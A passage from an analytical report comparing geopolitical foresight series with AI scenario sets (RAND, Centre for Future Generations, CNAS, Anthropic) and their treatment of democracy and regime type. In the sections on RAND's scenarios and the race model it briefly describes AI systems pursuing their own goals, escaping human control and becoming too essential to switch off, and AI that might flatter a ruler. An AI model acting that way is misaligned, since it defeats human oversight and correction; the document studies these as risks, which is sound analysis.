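The wider expectation failed as well. The Brussels Times' *Restore trust and build societal resilience* cites V-Dem's 2025 report, which found that 72% of people live in autocracies, the highest share since 1978. The forecast was already unreasonable when it was made, so later shocks don't explain its failure. ESPAS points out that the number of liberal democracies had peaked by 2009 on most counts, and that the political scientist Larry Diamond had warned of a "democratic recession" in 2008.

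The council had been more cautious in *Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008. It judged backsliding more likely than another wave of democratisation, though it remained optimistic about the long run. It also thought that economic setbacks might improve the prospects for pluralism in China, because the Communist Party's legitimacy depended on delivering prosperity, whereas four years later it saw prosperity as the trigger.

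Both mechanisms could be real. A slump may discredit a ruling party, and a rich, educated population may demand a say in government. But without conditions for when each applies, the two together can explain Chinese democratisation after any economic outcome, so they don't help predict it. A scenario builder could therefore use the series to argue either that an AI boom would democratise China or that missing the boom would.

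The council used China, the most important country in its forecast, as an example of the link between income and democracy, and the prediction was wrong. China's case alone does not refute the link, since "often" allows exceptions and the rich Gulf monarchies were already among them. Political scientists have long disputed whether growth creates democracies or mainly helps existing ones survive. An AI scenario should not assume that reaching an income threshold is enough to change a regime.

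The mood of these exercises also changes quickly. Mathew Burrows was the principal author of *Global Trends 2030* and later wrote *Global Risks 2035* for the Atlantic Council. The foreword to the later report says that he was optimistic when he wrote the earlier one, but that four years later he feared what was coming. The two reports' horizons are only five years apart. A scenario builder should therefore check when a source was written before borrowing its outlook, and compare it with an edition from a different political moment.

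### Speed and ideology

Before starting on *Global Trends 2030*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of the four previous editions, and it summarises the criticisms in the report's introduction. The reviewers thought that the council had generally been right about the direction of change, with China rising and Russia declining, but that China's power had consistently grown faster than expected. They also saw a broader tendency to underestimate rates of change.

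Later events fit that criticism. The National Intelligence Council concedes in the 2040 edition that it had forecast new diseases in earlier editions, and even imagined a pandemic, without grasping how disruptive one could be. Similarly, on terrorism, an edition from before the September 2001 attacks discussed threats to military and diplomatic facilities abroad but mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil, according to The Washington Times (2012). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has criticised the series, told the newspaper that people inside and outside the intelligence agencies had seen the trend but lacked the imagination to foresee such an attack. He also called the council's task extremely hard.

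In these cases, the forecasts were more reliable about the direction of change than about its size or speed. A writer on advanced AI can therefore borrow a claim such as "surveillance will become cheaper" with more confidence than a forecast of how fast that will happen. Borrowing the predicted speed is especially risky when the main disagreement about AI is how fast it will improve.

The reviewers also asked for more attention to ideology, though they granted that the concept is vague and hard to measure. They did not necessarily expect another doctrine on the scale of fascism or communism. They recommended studying smaller shifts in beliefs and feelings that drive behaviour, even if nobody would call those shifts an ideology.

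The passage on China in the same volume shows why this was good advice. Income, education and age structure describe the population and can be measured. The beliefs of Communist Party leaders, and what they would do to stay in power, are harder to model, but they strongly affected the result. The ESPAS paper corrects the same omission for democracies by describing backsliding as "a strategy, not an accident". AI scenarios can also make this omission, since computing power and investment are easier to project than the intentions of the people who control them.

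### What can be scored

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the average over many forecasts shows how accurate the forecaster is.

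This formula cannot be applied to a scenario without a probability. Readers cannot supply one by dividing 100% equally among the scenarios in a set, because such sets do not cover every possibility and their scenarios may overlap. The OECD describes its three scenarios as a few among an infinite number, and the UK ministry says that none of the worlds on its grid will appear in pure form. The future will probably match some details of several scenarios, and there is no rule for how many details must match for a scenario to count as correct.

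Smaller claims inside the scenarios and trend chapters are easier to judge. Readers can check at least the direction of a stated trend, and they can check a dated claim once its date has passed. They can test a conditional claim, which says that one thing will follow from another, once its condition holds.

The China passage in *Global Trends 2030* makes a dated claim, whose date was about right, and a conditional claim, which has failed so far. But "often a trigger" has no probability or deadline attached, so defenders of the conditional claim could count China as a late case indefinitely. If the council had given a country that crosses the threshold a 60% chance of becoming a democracy within ten years, the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.36 for a country that didn't, and readers could average that with the scores for other countries. Anyone who borrows such a claim for an AI scenario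 can add the missing probability and deadline, as long as they present these as their own.

### The dispute over probabilities

Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for measuring how well experts forecast, wanted the council to do this itself. In a *Foreign Policy* article on the Global Trends series, they asked whether the council could assign "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" to possible futures and proposed experiments to find out. The political scientist Jon Western quotes them at length in his reply, *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

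They argued that even someone who was 90% sure that the reports could not be improved should pay for the experiments, because government decisions are so large in scale that small gains in accuracy would be worth a lot. In an invented example, experiments with a 10% chance of improving $100 billion of decisions by 0.05% would have an expected gain of $5 million.

That sum depends on officials deciding differently, and Western doubted that they would. He suspected that policymakers get little from such reports and already have their own views of the future. He also objected that a forecast can turn out wrong because policymakers acted on it, and that a costly effort to improve accuracy might give leaders false confidence and lead them to react to events that were never certain.

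The objection about policy is the easiest to answer, since a forecaster can give separate probabilities for the cases where the government acts and where it does not. Leaving out the numbers does not prevent false confidence, which is a more serious worry. Readers already mistake the council's scenarios for forecasts, and a vivid story with no probability may mislead them more than one labelled with a 10% chance.

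In *Geopolitical Forecasting* (2021), Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues argue that the US government still relies mainly on qualitative expert analysis. They trace this complaint to 1973, when Henry Kissinger said he would like estimates of the "relevant betting odds". For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to learn why the intelligence agencies do not make systematic use of prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, or of polls that combine many people's probability estimates. The lack of systematic use is surprising because these methods often beat traditional intelligence analysis.

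But most of the evidence for their accuracy comes from questions that resolved within about a year. That evidence gives much weaker support to a probability for China's political system in 2040, and twenty-year forecasts can't be tested directly until twenty years have passed. Secret information would not help much either. Gregory Treverton, the former chair of the council, wrote for SMA that hardly any of it is useful beyond a year or so. He also wrote that his team consulted more than two thousand people for the 2017 edition.

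Defenders of scenarios answer that scenarios have purposes other than accuracy. The Atlantic Council's *Three worlds in 2035* says the real world might vaguely resemble one of its scenarios, but that they are mainly meant to show how today's actions and inactions could lead to better or worse results. The National Interest credits earlier Global Trends editions with identifying global pandemics and increased migration as possibilities. Western, too, wanted to keep the exercises because they force analysts to state their unspoken assumptions, though he thought the exercises probably reveal more about the present than about the future.

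The pandemic shows the limits of this defence. The council had warned of the danger, but the United States was still badly prepared. Ciocca and her co-authors see the failure as an argument for better forecasting, though officials who ignored a warning in words could also have ignored a numerical forecast.

*Future Indices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, combines the two approaches. CSET describes three scenarios for the next five years, which differ in the level of tension between the United States and China and in how well the AI industry does. It breaks each scenario down into near-term predictors and chooses one or more metrics for each. A crowd then forecasts the metrics, so nobody has to assign a probability to the scenario as a whole.

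A scenario builder could treat the council's democratic renaissance in the same way. Suitable metrics might be the number of leading Chinese AI researchers who move to democracies each year, or the number of elected leaders who weakened their courts and then lost an election. Forecasts for the next two years would show whether informed people expect the scenario's early steps to happen. They would not show that the later steps would follow, because a metric can change for unrelated reasons. For example, an American withdrawal from international bodies may reflect one administration's preferences rather than the weakness of democracies that the UK ministry's third pathway describes.

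### Criteria for choosing a source

A useful source explains cause and effect in steps that a scenario builder can test or replace one at a time. The ESPAS paper on democracy does this for democratic erosion, and the council's renaissance scenario does it for the effects of openness, though some of its steps are weak. The OECD's comparison table mostly lists outcomes. It can suggest a starting situation, such as general AI arriving without alignment standards, but the builder then has to work out the politics.

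The scenario builder should make the time horizon explicit and check what the source expects of AI within it. The UK ministry looks as far as 2055 but treats AI mainly as a trend towards more automated economies and societies. Someone who expects advanced AI in the 2030s would consider that assumption wrong for the later decades of the ministry's pathways.

Claims about the state of democracy need a named measure as well as a date. In 2024, ESPAS put a third of the world's population under authoritarian rule, and a year later V-Dem reported 72% in autocracies. The figures differ mainly because the measures do. ESPAS used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which has a separate class for hybrid regimes and still counts India as a flawed democracy, while V-Dem classes India as an autocracy. A scenario that takes its starting point from one index and its later figures from the other would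 show a large decline in democracy that did not happen.

The sponsor's viewpoint affects which futures seem worth describing. In a comparison of the American and OECD scenarios, New Security Beat notes that the council wrote mainly to inform the Biden administration about security challenges, while the OECD was thinking about its own role. An organisation that hopes to bridge rival blocs has a reason not to say which political system works better. The UK ministry's second pathway, in which the existing order survives, starts with Ukraine prevailing with the support of a united West. ESPAS ends its discussion of each trend with what the trend could mean for the EU.

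All these sponsors are democracies or organisations made up mostly of democracies, so democratic decline unsurprisingly appears as a threat and democratic revival as good news. A builder can look for bias by swapping the countries in a causal claim. If a source claims that polarisation paralyses policy in a democracy, it should explain why hidden rivalries within a ruling party would not do the same in an autocracy. A study written for the Chinese government would be a useful comparison, though it would need the same test.

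Agreement between sources counts for less when their authors have worked together. The OECD discussed its scenarios with the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote Global Trends, and published them within months of the 2040 edition. Both publications include a scenario in which the world splits into separate blocs, but the two groups may not have reached the idea independently.

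## What AI scenario sets have taken over

Builders of AI scenarios openly borrow methods from general foresight, but there is little sign that they took their ideas about democracy from it. A borrowing is documented if the builders name their source. If they don't, two works may be similar because both draw on an earlier source, or because they describe the same world.

Two sets of AI scenarios appeared in July 2025. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures and was written for RAND, a US research organisation. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five, each with two endings, and was written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

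Three other works cover similar ground. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, contrasts a world in which the United States keeps its lead over China with one in which China catches up. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) follows the rivalry through four phases, from both states pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) to both having it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in every field.

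| Work | What separates the futures | Horizon | Place of regime type | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation; who gains power | No end year | Secondary variable; driver in one scenario | Assumption-based planning, literature review, 26 interviews |
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed of progress; concentration of development | 2025 to about 2032 | Not a parameter | Morphological analysis, expert feedback |
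| CNAS | Which state has AGI | No dates | Political effects of AGI can change national power | Informed speculation from the history of the rivalry |
| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | How the race ends | Until it ends | None if AI advances fast; a weakness of democracies if it stalls | Analysis of states' strategies |
| Anthropic | Size of the US lead over China | 2028 | Label of both scenarios; said to shape the rules for AI | Policy argument |

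### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They assume it is possible and will transform the world, and they look for the futures with the largest effects, even unlikely ones. Their method draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND described in a 1993 manual. A planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, looks for those that could fail, and chooses signposts that would give early warning. Pavel and colleagues instead start with a short story about each future, then list the assumptions it needs. Their RAND report gives few measurable signposts, so readers who want to monitor an assumption have to devise their own.

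The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. It then revised the drafts into a grid of eight scenarios.

| | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
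| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The columns of this grid are outcomes, so it does not combine two independent uncertainties. For each starting point, Pavel and colleagues asked how each outcome could come about. This is a reasonable way to write scenarios, but the causes can change from cell to cell. The team also acknowledges that the two axes influence each other.

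They say they chose centralisation as an axis because their interviewees regularly called it important and because US policy can affect it, for instance through export controls on chips. They classify the relative benefit of AGI for authoritarian and liberal regimes as a "related variable", to be discussed in scenarios where it is particularly important.

The interviews were unlikely to produce regime type as an axis. The team showed interviewees early scenarios about whether humans would succeed in governing AGI and, if not, whether AI, one country or alliance, or nonstate actors would end up in control. The interview protocol included a question about what would follow if the US government took over AI development, but none about how this would affect the US government itself. Some interviewees still warned that concentrating power in a few states or companies could threaten democracy,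 but none of the eight scenarios develops this into a story about a democracy losing its elections or courts. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly interviewed AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over into the scenarios.

### Democracy and American advantage

The outcome axis measures American power relative to its level before AGI. In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up roughly equal, which counts as a gain for US adversaries because the United States has lost its lead. The grid has no column for whether any country becomes more or less democratic.

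Democracy therefore plays no part in the plot of "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", despite the title. Companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips and data. The story mentions neither elections nor civil liberties, and its assumptions concern investment, talent, allied cooperation and safe AI. The plot would still work if every ally became an autocracy but kept its factories and export controls.

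The New '90s has a similar gap. In it, AI favours attackers over defenders, so the US government takes direct control of AI development and decides who else may have the technology. Pavel and colleagues assume that policymakers find ways to govern AGI well, and that AGI at least does not undermine the state's legitimacy. But a government with sole control of the most capable AI might use it against domestic opponents. If it did, and stopped holding free elections, the scenario would stay in the same cell as long as American power kept growing. If China became democratic and overtook the United States, that would presumably still count as an adversary's success.

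RAND's earlier *AI and Geopolitics* uses similar labels. In its "Chinese Surprise" scenario, policymakers in "advanced, democratic economies" overlook Chinese progress until Chinese companies and institutes leap ahead. The description groups the countries by regime and wealth, but the scenario is about losing a technological lead.

Anthropic ties democracy to American advantage more explicitly. Democracies set the norms for AI in its first scenario, and authoritarian regimes set them in its second. The outcome depends on American policy on chips and on the copying of American models. Anthropic thinks the United States may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightens policy on both. The company also lists political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts of the competition, but sets it aside and does not consider whether the leading democracies would stay democratic.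 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls it recommends, which is a reason to check its assumptions carefully.

The labels "democracy" and "autocracy" currently describe the chip supply chain fairly well. Anthropic names the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as the chain's main builders, and all five are democracies. But alliances could also explain this pattern, so a scenario set should treat which country leads and how its rulers can lose power as separate questions.

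In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenges the two-way choice itself. He doubts that there are separate American and Chinese systems to choose between, since companies such as the American start-up Perplexity have offered subscribers a Chinese model. He also thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression will take hold around the world if China keeps pace in AI, and he compares that reasoning to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy.

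Ding's comparison is a better reply to Anthropic's concern about new autocracies than to its concern about existing ones. Anthropic's evidence is that Chinese surveillance exports have helped existing autocrats stifle dissent. The internet scholars Ding quotes doubt that Chinese technology would increase repression among governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. Both could be right, in which case Chinese leadership would make autocracies harder to overthrow without turning democracies into new ones.

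CNAS separates the two ideas more clearly in its recommendations. It wants the United States to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer AGI that is compatible with democracy and does not needlessly constrain other countries' choices. This implies that American AGI could be incompatible with democracy or could constrain other countries needlessly. An earlier report, CNAS (2025), is similarly cautious. It calls China's edge in using AI for state power especially regrettable to the extent that the rivalry is a struggle between democracy and autocracy.

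AI writers also cause confusion by using "democratise" to mean "make widely available". In The Wild Frontier, cheap AGI spreads and democratises the ability to build advanced systems, while governments of every kind lose power to companies, criminals and political radicals. Passages that use the word this way don't belong in a search of a scenario set for claims about democracy.

### Regime type as a cause

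Authoritarian Advantage is the only one of RAND's eight scenarios in which regime type is the main cause of the outcome. In it, AGI favours authoritarian regimes. China uses it to monitor dissidents and replace low-skilled workers, and sells surveillance systems in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The United States struggles with disinformation, unemployment and unrest, turns to protectionism and alienates its allies.

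This cell is supposed to show the effect of one actor leading AGI development. But China wins through commercialisation and social integration, so the plot would be much the same if AGI were widely available and China were better at using it.

Pavel and colleagues suggest several ways AGI could favor autocracies. It could process enough data to overcome the inefficiencies of central control. It could make surveillance far more comprehensive. It could also give dictators the honest advice that their subordinates are often afraid to give. Privacy law, civil liberties and public consultation may also slow adoption in democracies.

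The studies they cite on Chinese surveillance and AI-assisted city management show that the state already uses AI for control, but not that this makes China more productive or powerful than its rivals. The claim about advice relies on AGI "being inherently loyal and presumably truthful", whereas the AGIs in The AGI Coup pursue their own goals and escape human control. A dictator could trust an AGI's advice only if someone had first solved the alignment problem. Even then, officials who fear the ruler would choose the training data and test the answers, so the system might learn to flatter him too. A later section discusses whether AI also frees rulers from depending on soldiers and workers.

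The speed of adoption in democracies also varies between scenarios without explanation. American companies, universities and agencies integrate AGI quickly in the coalition scenario, while democratic procedures may hinder adoption in Authoritarian Advantage. *Global Trends 2040* is similarly inconsistent about state direction in China. Anyone reusing either set of scenarios would have to specify what makes a regime's practices helpful or harmful.

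In The AGI Coup, a few companies develop AGI hastily and with poor safeguards. Companies and armies come to rely on the systems, which coordinate and become too essential to switch off. Pavel and colleagues compare a takeover by military AIs to a classic military coup but do not try to explain how it would unfold, because they think human models of regime change apply poorly to AGI.

That may be right for a coup by machines. But a president, general or company head who uses obedient AI to seize power is a more familiar case, and existing knowledge of coups would apply to much of it. No RAND scenario covers this case. The AGI Coup scenario requires AI that disobeys, so a set that uses it to represent the loss of self-government leaves out futures in which alignment works and a person uses AI to seize power.

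Regime type has one other causal role, in Mushroom Cloud Computing. In that scenario, China considers radical action, perhaps over Taiwan, partly because it fears economic strangulation and "faltering regime control". Mushroom Cloud Computing does not address whether an elected government afraid of losing the next election would take similar risks.

### What the Centre for Future Generations counted

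Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) through two variables. The first is whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and the second is whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The two variables rest on a longer procedure, which the centre documents in unusual detail.

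The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another and set aside others as too early or too late in the chain of causes. The nine include automated AI research, alignment methods that work for very capable systems, a narrow American lead over China, powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and a binding international safety agreement. The team does not list regime type among its parameters.

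It next used morphological analysis, which combines the possible values of many factors and discards combinations that do not fit together. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of them, or 128, if no other rule has already removed some. One rule excludes combinations with an escalating US–China race for strategic advantage in AI but no automated AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a security priority without that automation. The rivalry in these scenarios therefore depends on AI progress, whereas ideological competition in *Global Trends 2040* does not. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, revised them with the help of 20 outside experts, and gave them no probabilities.

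The longer list did include some political factors. The Centre for Future Generations classified the 2024 US presidential election as upstream because it mainly shapes the conditions for other events, such as export controls. It also classified public backlash as upstream, defining it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. The Centre expected such a backlash to make a halt or a treaty more likely, but public opinion affects policy differently in the three places. European voters can elect a party that promises a halt, while Chinese citizens would depend on their government fearing unrest or choosing to listen.

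Democracy also appears as something AI might damage. AI persuasion that shifts election outcomes by more than 3% meets the threshold for large-scale misuse. In Decentralised Mayhem, one ending of Plateau, hackers and propagandists exploit an open-weight model and public trust collapses. The United States, the EU and China then hastily pass matching laws against publishing the most powerful models. The story does not distinguish between how elected legislatures and the Chinese Communist Party came to agree.

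Silicon Blackmail, one ending of the Big AI scenario, comes closer to a change in who rules, because a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. It resembles the Joint Research Centre's Big Tech Power Grab, described in the previous section. But the scenario set that includes Big AI does not list the Joint Research Centre's study among its inspirations, and the size of today's AI companies could have suggested the idea on its own.

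### A model with one decisive factor

Leaving out regime type makes most sense if *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is right that access to AI capabilities "overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes". The paper assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous development and that states heavily back their national programmes. Once AI does most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader pulls further ahead until it can overpower everyone else, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

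The race can end in three ways. States that are falling behind may attack the leader's programme while they still can, starting a war between superpowers. The leader's AI may escape human control, which is irreversible in the model. Or the leader may keep control and dominate the other states. The first two outcomes do not depend on whether the leader is a democracy. Middle powers have little chance of competing, so their remaining option is a "Vassal's Wager", siding with one superpower and hoping that it wins, though they would have no protection against a victorious patron.

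Whether the leader's advantage must grow depends on how one measures it. If both states follow the same path of progress and one is τ months behind, the lag stays at τ months however fast both improve. If the leader's capability at time t is A(t), the follower's is A(t − τ), and the gap between them, A(t) − A(t − τ), grows only if progress accelerates. As an invented example, if capability doubles every four months, a six-month lag makes the leader 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable as the follower. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lag makes it 2⁶ = 64 times as capable. The lag can shrink if the follower steals models or the leader pauses to make its systems safer.

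This is why some writers on AI care so much about small leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". The paper also lists capabilities that might turn such a lead into dominance, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating.

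CNAS disagrees that AGI would automatically make a state dominant. The state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and CNAS thinks this could sometimes be unworkable. Pavel and colleagues are also unsure that technical leadership brings a geopolitical advantage, because following closely behind might be enough.

Past technologies mostly support those who doubt that AI will spread quickly. ChinAI reports that more than ten general-purpose technologies in Ding's research spread slowly through economies, and that electricity took decades to transform armies. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate despite having strong domestic suppliers. Anthropic, by contrast, expects a regime to field new military AI capabilities within weeks.

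Ding's cases are weaker evidence about a technology that can improve itself, as he partly concedes. In his example of AI-assisted development, a small team at OpenAI spent its Fridays cleaning up poor AI output. This shows that organisations have to adjust to AI, but not how long the adjustment takes once AI can do some of it. His historical cases are also less relevant if a single capability can be decisive without wide adoption. For example, a capable agency could carry out a cyberattack that disabled a rival's nuclear forces even if AI had not transformed its country's economy.

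The single-factor claim is therefore most plausible when progress accelerates sharply and a few organisations can use the results directly. If AI first has to spread through hospitals, factories and armies, it matters how well governments and markets absorb it, and regime type may affect that. The model allows for this difference. If progress stalls before AI can automate its own research, the model no longer predicts that one factor will decide the outcome, and it predicts greater risks for democracies than for other states.

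### What the sets borrowed

The best-documented way AI scenario sets have borrowed from earlier work is in their format. Pavel and colleagues cite RAND's own planning methods. The Centre for Future Generations credits a RAND study of emerging technology for linking capabilities to military contingencies, and Shell's energy scenarios for combining numbers with narratives. It also credits a detailed 2021 AI story by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for its close view of the near future. The Centre took morphological analysis partly from Norwegian security planning, and saw the British government's use of the method for AI scenarios as confirmation of its choice. It says the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways used in climate research reminded it to set AI within patterns of governance capacity and inequality. Neither governance capacity nor inequality became one of its nine core parameters,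 so this borrowing affected the format more than the content.

*Global Trends* is not among these acknowledged sources. RAND's report does not list the series in its references, and the Centre for Future Generations does not name it among its inspirations. However, RAND and CNAS contributed to *Global Trends 2040*, so ways of thinking could have spread through colleagues, in either direction.

The actors in AI scenario sets resemble those in general foresight reports: the United States, China, a dependent or divided Europe, and sometimes companies or nonstate groups. This similarity could have arisen without borrowing. Virtually all of RAND's interviewees named China as the second most advanced country in AI, so a scenario writer who had never seen a foresight report would probably also choose the United States and China as the main actors. The treatment of AI itself as an actor comes from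 writing on AI safety, not from the older political scenarios.

The regime labels have a more direct source than *Global Trends*. RAND's report lists Aschenbrenner's essay series, which includes a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail", among existing accounts of AGI's consequences. The contrast between democracies and autocracies is also common in American foreign policy, so its use in both reports is weak evidence that *Global Trends 2040* influenced RAND's.

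The clearest acknowledged case of an AI scenario set taking a causal claim about regime type from general foresight involves an expectation that failed. Pavel and colleagues cite *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, as an example of Cold War speculation that central planning might outperform markets. They say this fear had proved unfounded by 1991, but suggest that AGI could remove the weaknesses in central planning that made it unfounded. An advocate of Authoritarian Advantage should explain why AGI would remove those weaknesses, and pointing to better surveillance alone would not be enough.

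There is no documentation that the other causal similarities were borrowed. The renaissance scenario and RAND's coalition of democracies both link innovation among allies to geopolitical success. Authoritarian Advantage resembles A World Adrift, in which disorder paralyses democracies while China copes, but in Authoritarian Advantage the disorder is caused by a technological breakthrough that A World Adrift doesn't include.

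Agreement among the AI sets is also less independent than it looks. Pavel and colleagues thank Jeff Alstott of RAND for supporting their report, and the Centre for Future Generations includes him in its list of experts. Pavel and colleagues cite later work by Kokotajlo, whom the Centre also consulted. Both sets use centralisation as an axis, which may reflect a view common in this circle.

### What the sets left out

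Demography, a foundation of the council's projections, has almost disappeared from the AI scenarios. In the Plateau scenario, ageing populations are a reason European governments want open models that could help with healthcare. A short horizon justifies most of this omission. The age structure of China or Germany will change little by 2032, and AI that did most work would make a shrinking workforce less important. The omission is harder to justify in RAND's scenarios, which concern long-run outcomes and have no end date. In some of them, AGI development is slow, contested or restricted by treaty, so ageing would have time to matter.

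Public trust gets less attention than it should. It falls when disinformation spreads in Authoritarian Advantage and when hackers strike in Decentralised Mayhem, but it is not a variable in either set. A short horizon does not justify leaving it out. In the council's Latin American and Caribbean example, satisfaction with democracy fell steeply in eight years, about the length of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. A government that enters the AI transition with little public trust may find it harder to persuade people to accept job losses, emergency powers or a treaty with a rival.

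In the AI scenarios, developing countries have lost most of their influence over the outcome. In the renaissance scenario, large emerging countries help decide which system prevails by choosing a political model. In Authoritarian Advantage, Africa and Latin America are markets for Chinese surveillance. RAND's grid also has no column for the United States and China both gaining power over everyone else. Pavel and colleagues considered this outcome but included it in the first two columns because they judged that such gains usually favour one side. To a citizen of Kenya or Brazil, their own country's loss of influence may matter more than whether the United States gains alone or alongside China.

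### Whether to leave regime type out

Scenario builders have several good reasons to omit regime type. If capability decides who wins, adding regime type complicates the set without improving its account of the race. Each new yes-or-no parameter also doubles the number of combinations, from 512 to 1,024 in the Centre for Future Generations' set. Policymakers in Washington can change export rules more easily than China's political system, so an axis based on centralisation gives them more to act on. Leaving out regime type also keeps builders from assuming something flattering about their own side.

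These reasons apply mainly to regime type as an axis or driver, and do not justify ignoring it as an outcome. In the model of the race, two leaders with equal capabilities would win in the same way, but the people under them could live very differently afterwards. Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends partly on whether anyone can remove the winner.

AI could change the regime in the leading state during the race. In ECPS's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, the analyst Tom Davidson warns that frontier AI could create unprecedented concentrations of political, corporate and military power. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a Canadian workshop, lists "global tyranny" among the risks of AI, along with war between AI superpowers. These are expert judgements and do not establish how likely such an outcome is. But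 Davidson was also on the Centre for Future Generations' expert panel, and RAND's interviewees raised a similar concern, so the people advising on these scenario sets knew of a danger that the sets' variables do not cover.

Regime type might matter even in the race that the single-factor model describes. The model assumes that superpowers keep racing unless a rival stops them. In a democracy, an alarmed public could vote for a government that halts its AI programme, whether or not the other side does the same. That would either take the leader out of the race or open the way to an agreement. Scenario builders can reject this possibility, perhaps because the race would move too fast for an election to affect it, but they should give their reason.

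Democracy is hard to measure, but that does not justify leaving it out of scenarios. *AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 general indicators of democratic health to compare 27 countries. The weights in such an index are open to dispute, and a high score does not show that AI will cause democratic decline. Scenario builders need much less than an index. They could end each scenario with a sentence on whether people in the leading country can still vote their government out, and what in the story made that more or less likely.

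## Measuring regime change and fitting it to AI timelines

In a scenario, "democracy declines" could mean that a country loses a few points on an index, drops from one regime class to another, or starts a long decline whose outcome is still unknown. These events happen at different rates, so a scenario writer who wants to attach a probability has to pick one first. The writer then needs an annual rate for that event and the number of years the scenario covers. The number of years depends on when advanced AI arrives, and people disagree about that by decades.

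### How the indices work

V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts to rate specific features of politics, such as how hard a government tries to censor the media. Most of the scales run from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines the ratings, adjusts for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are, and gives each estimate a margin of error. V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, the right to vote, and the freedoms of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and the legislature place on the executive. Both run from 0 to 1.

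The four regime classes come from drawing dividing lines through the same data. A country close to a line may be misclassified, so V-Dem marks such countries as a "grey zone". One of them is Indonesia, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, although the margin of error is wide enough that it could be a democracy.

Freedom House, an American non-profit, has rated political rights and civil liberties around the world since 1972. Its analysts answer 25 questions about each country, worth up to four points each, and outside advisers review the scores. Freedom House uses the results to class each country as free, partly free or not free. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, notes that this is not strictly a measure of democracy, although many writers take "free" to mean democratic.

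A builder can also count episodes of decline instead of using scores or classes. In V-Dem's method, an episode starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in one year on the Electoral Democracy Index, if the total fall later reaches 0.10. According to *How democracies prevail* (2021), a study of democratic decline since 1900, an episode ends when the country goes about five years without another such fall, gains 0.03 in a single year, or gains 0.10 over five years. For example, a democracy that slips from 0.80 to 0.72 has no episode yet, but if it reaches 0.69, V-Dem records one and dates its start back to the first fall.

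Regime classes are better for judging whether people can still vote their government out. Episodes are better for early warning, because a country can lose a good deal of democracy and stay in the same class, or move to another class after a very small change.

### The figures for 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies (31 liberal and 56 electoral) and 92 autocracies (57 electoral and 35 closed) at the end of 2025. Because some countries fall in a grey zone between democracy and autocracy, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies. Democracy is declining in 44 countries and improving in 18.

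The size of the decline since the peak depends heavily on how V-Dem averages the Liberal Democracy Index across countries.

| Average | Peak | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| Weighted by size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

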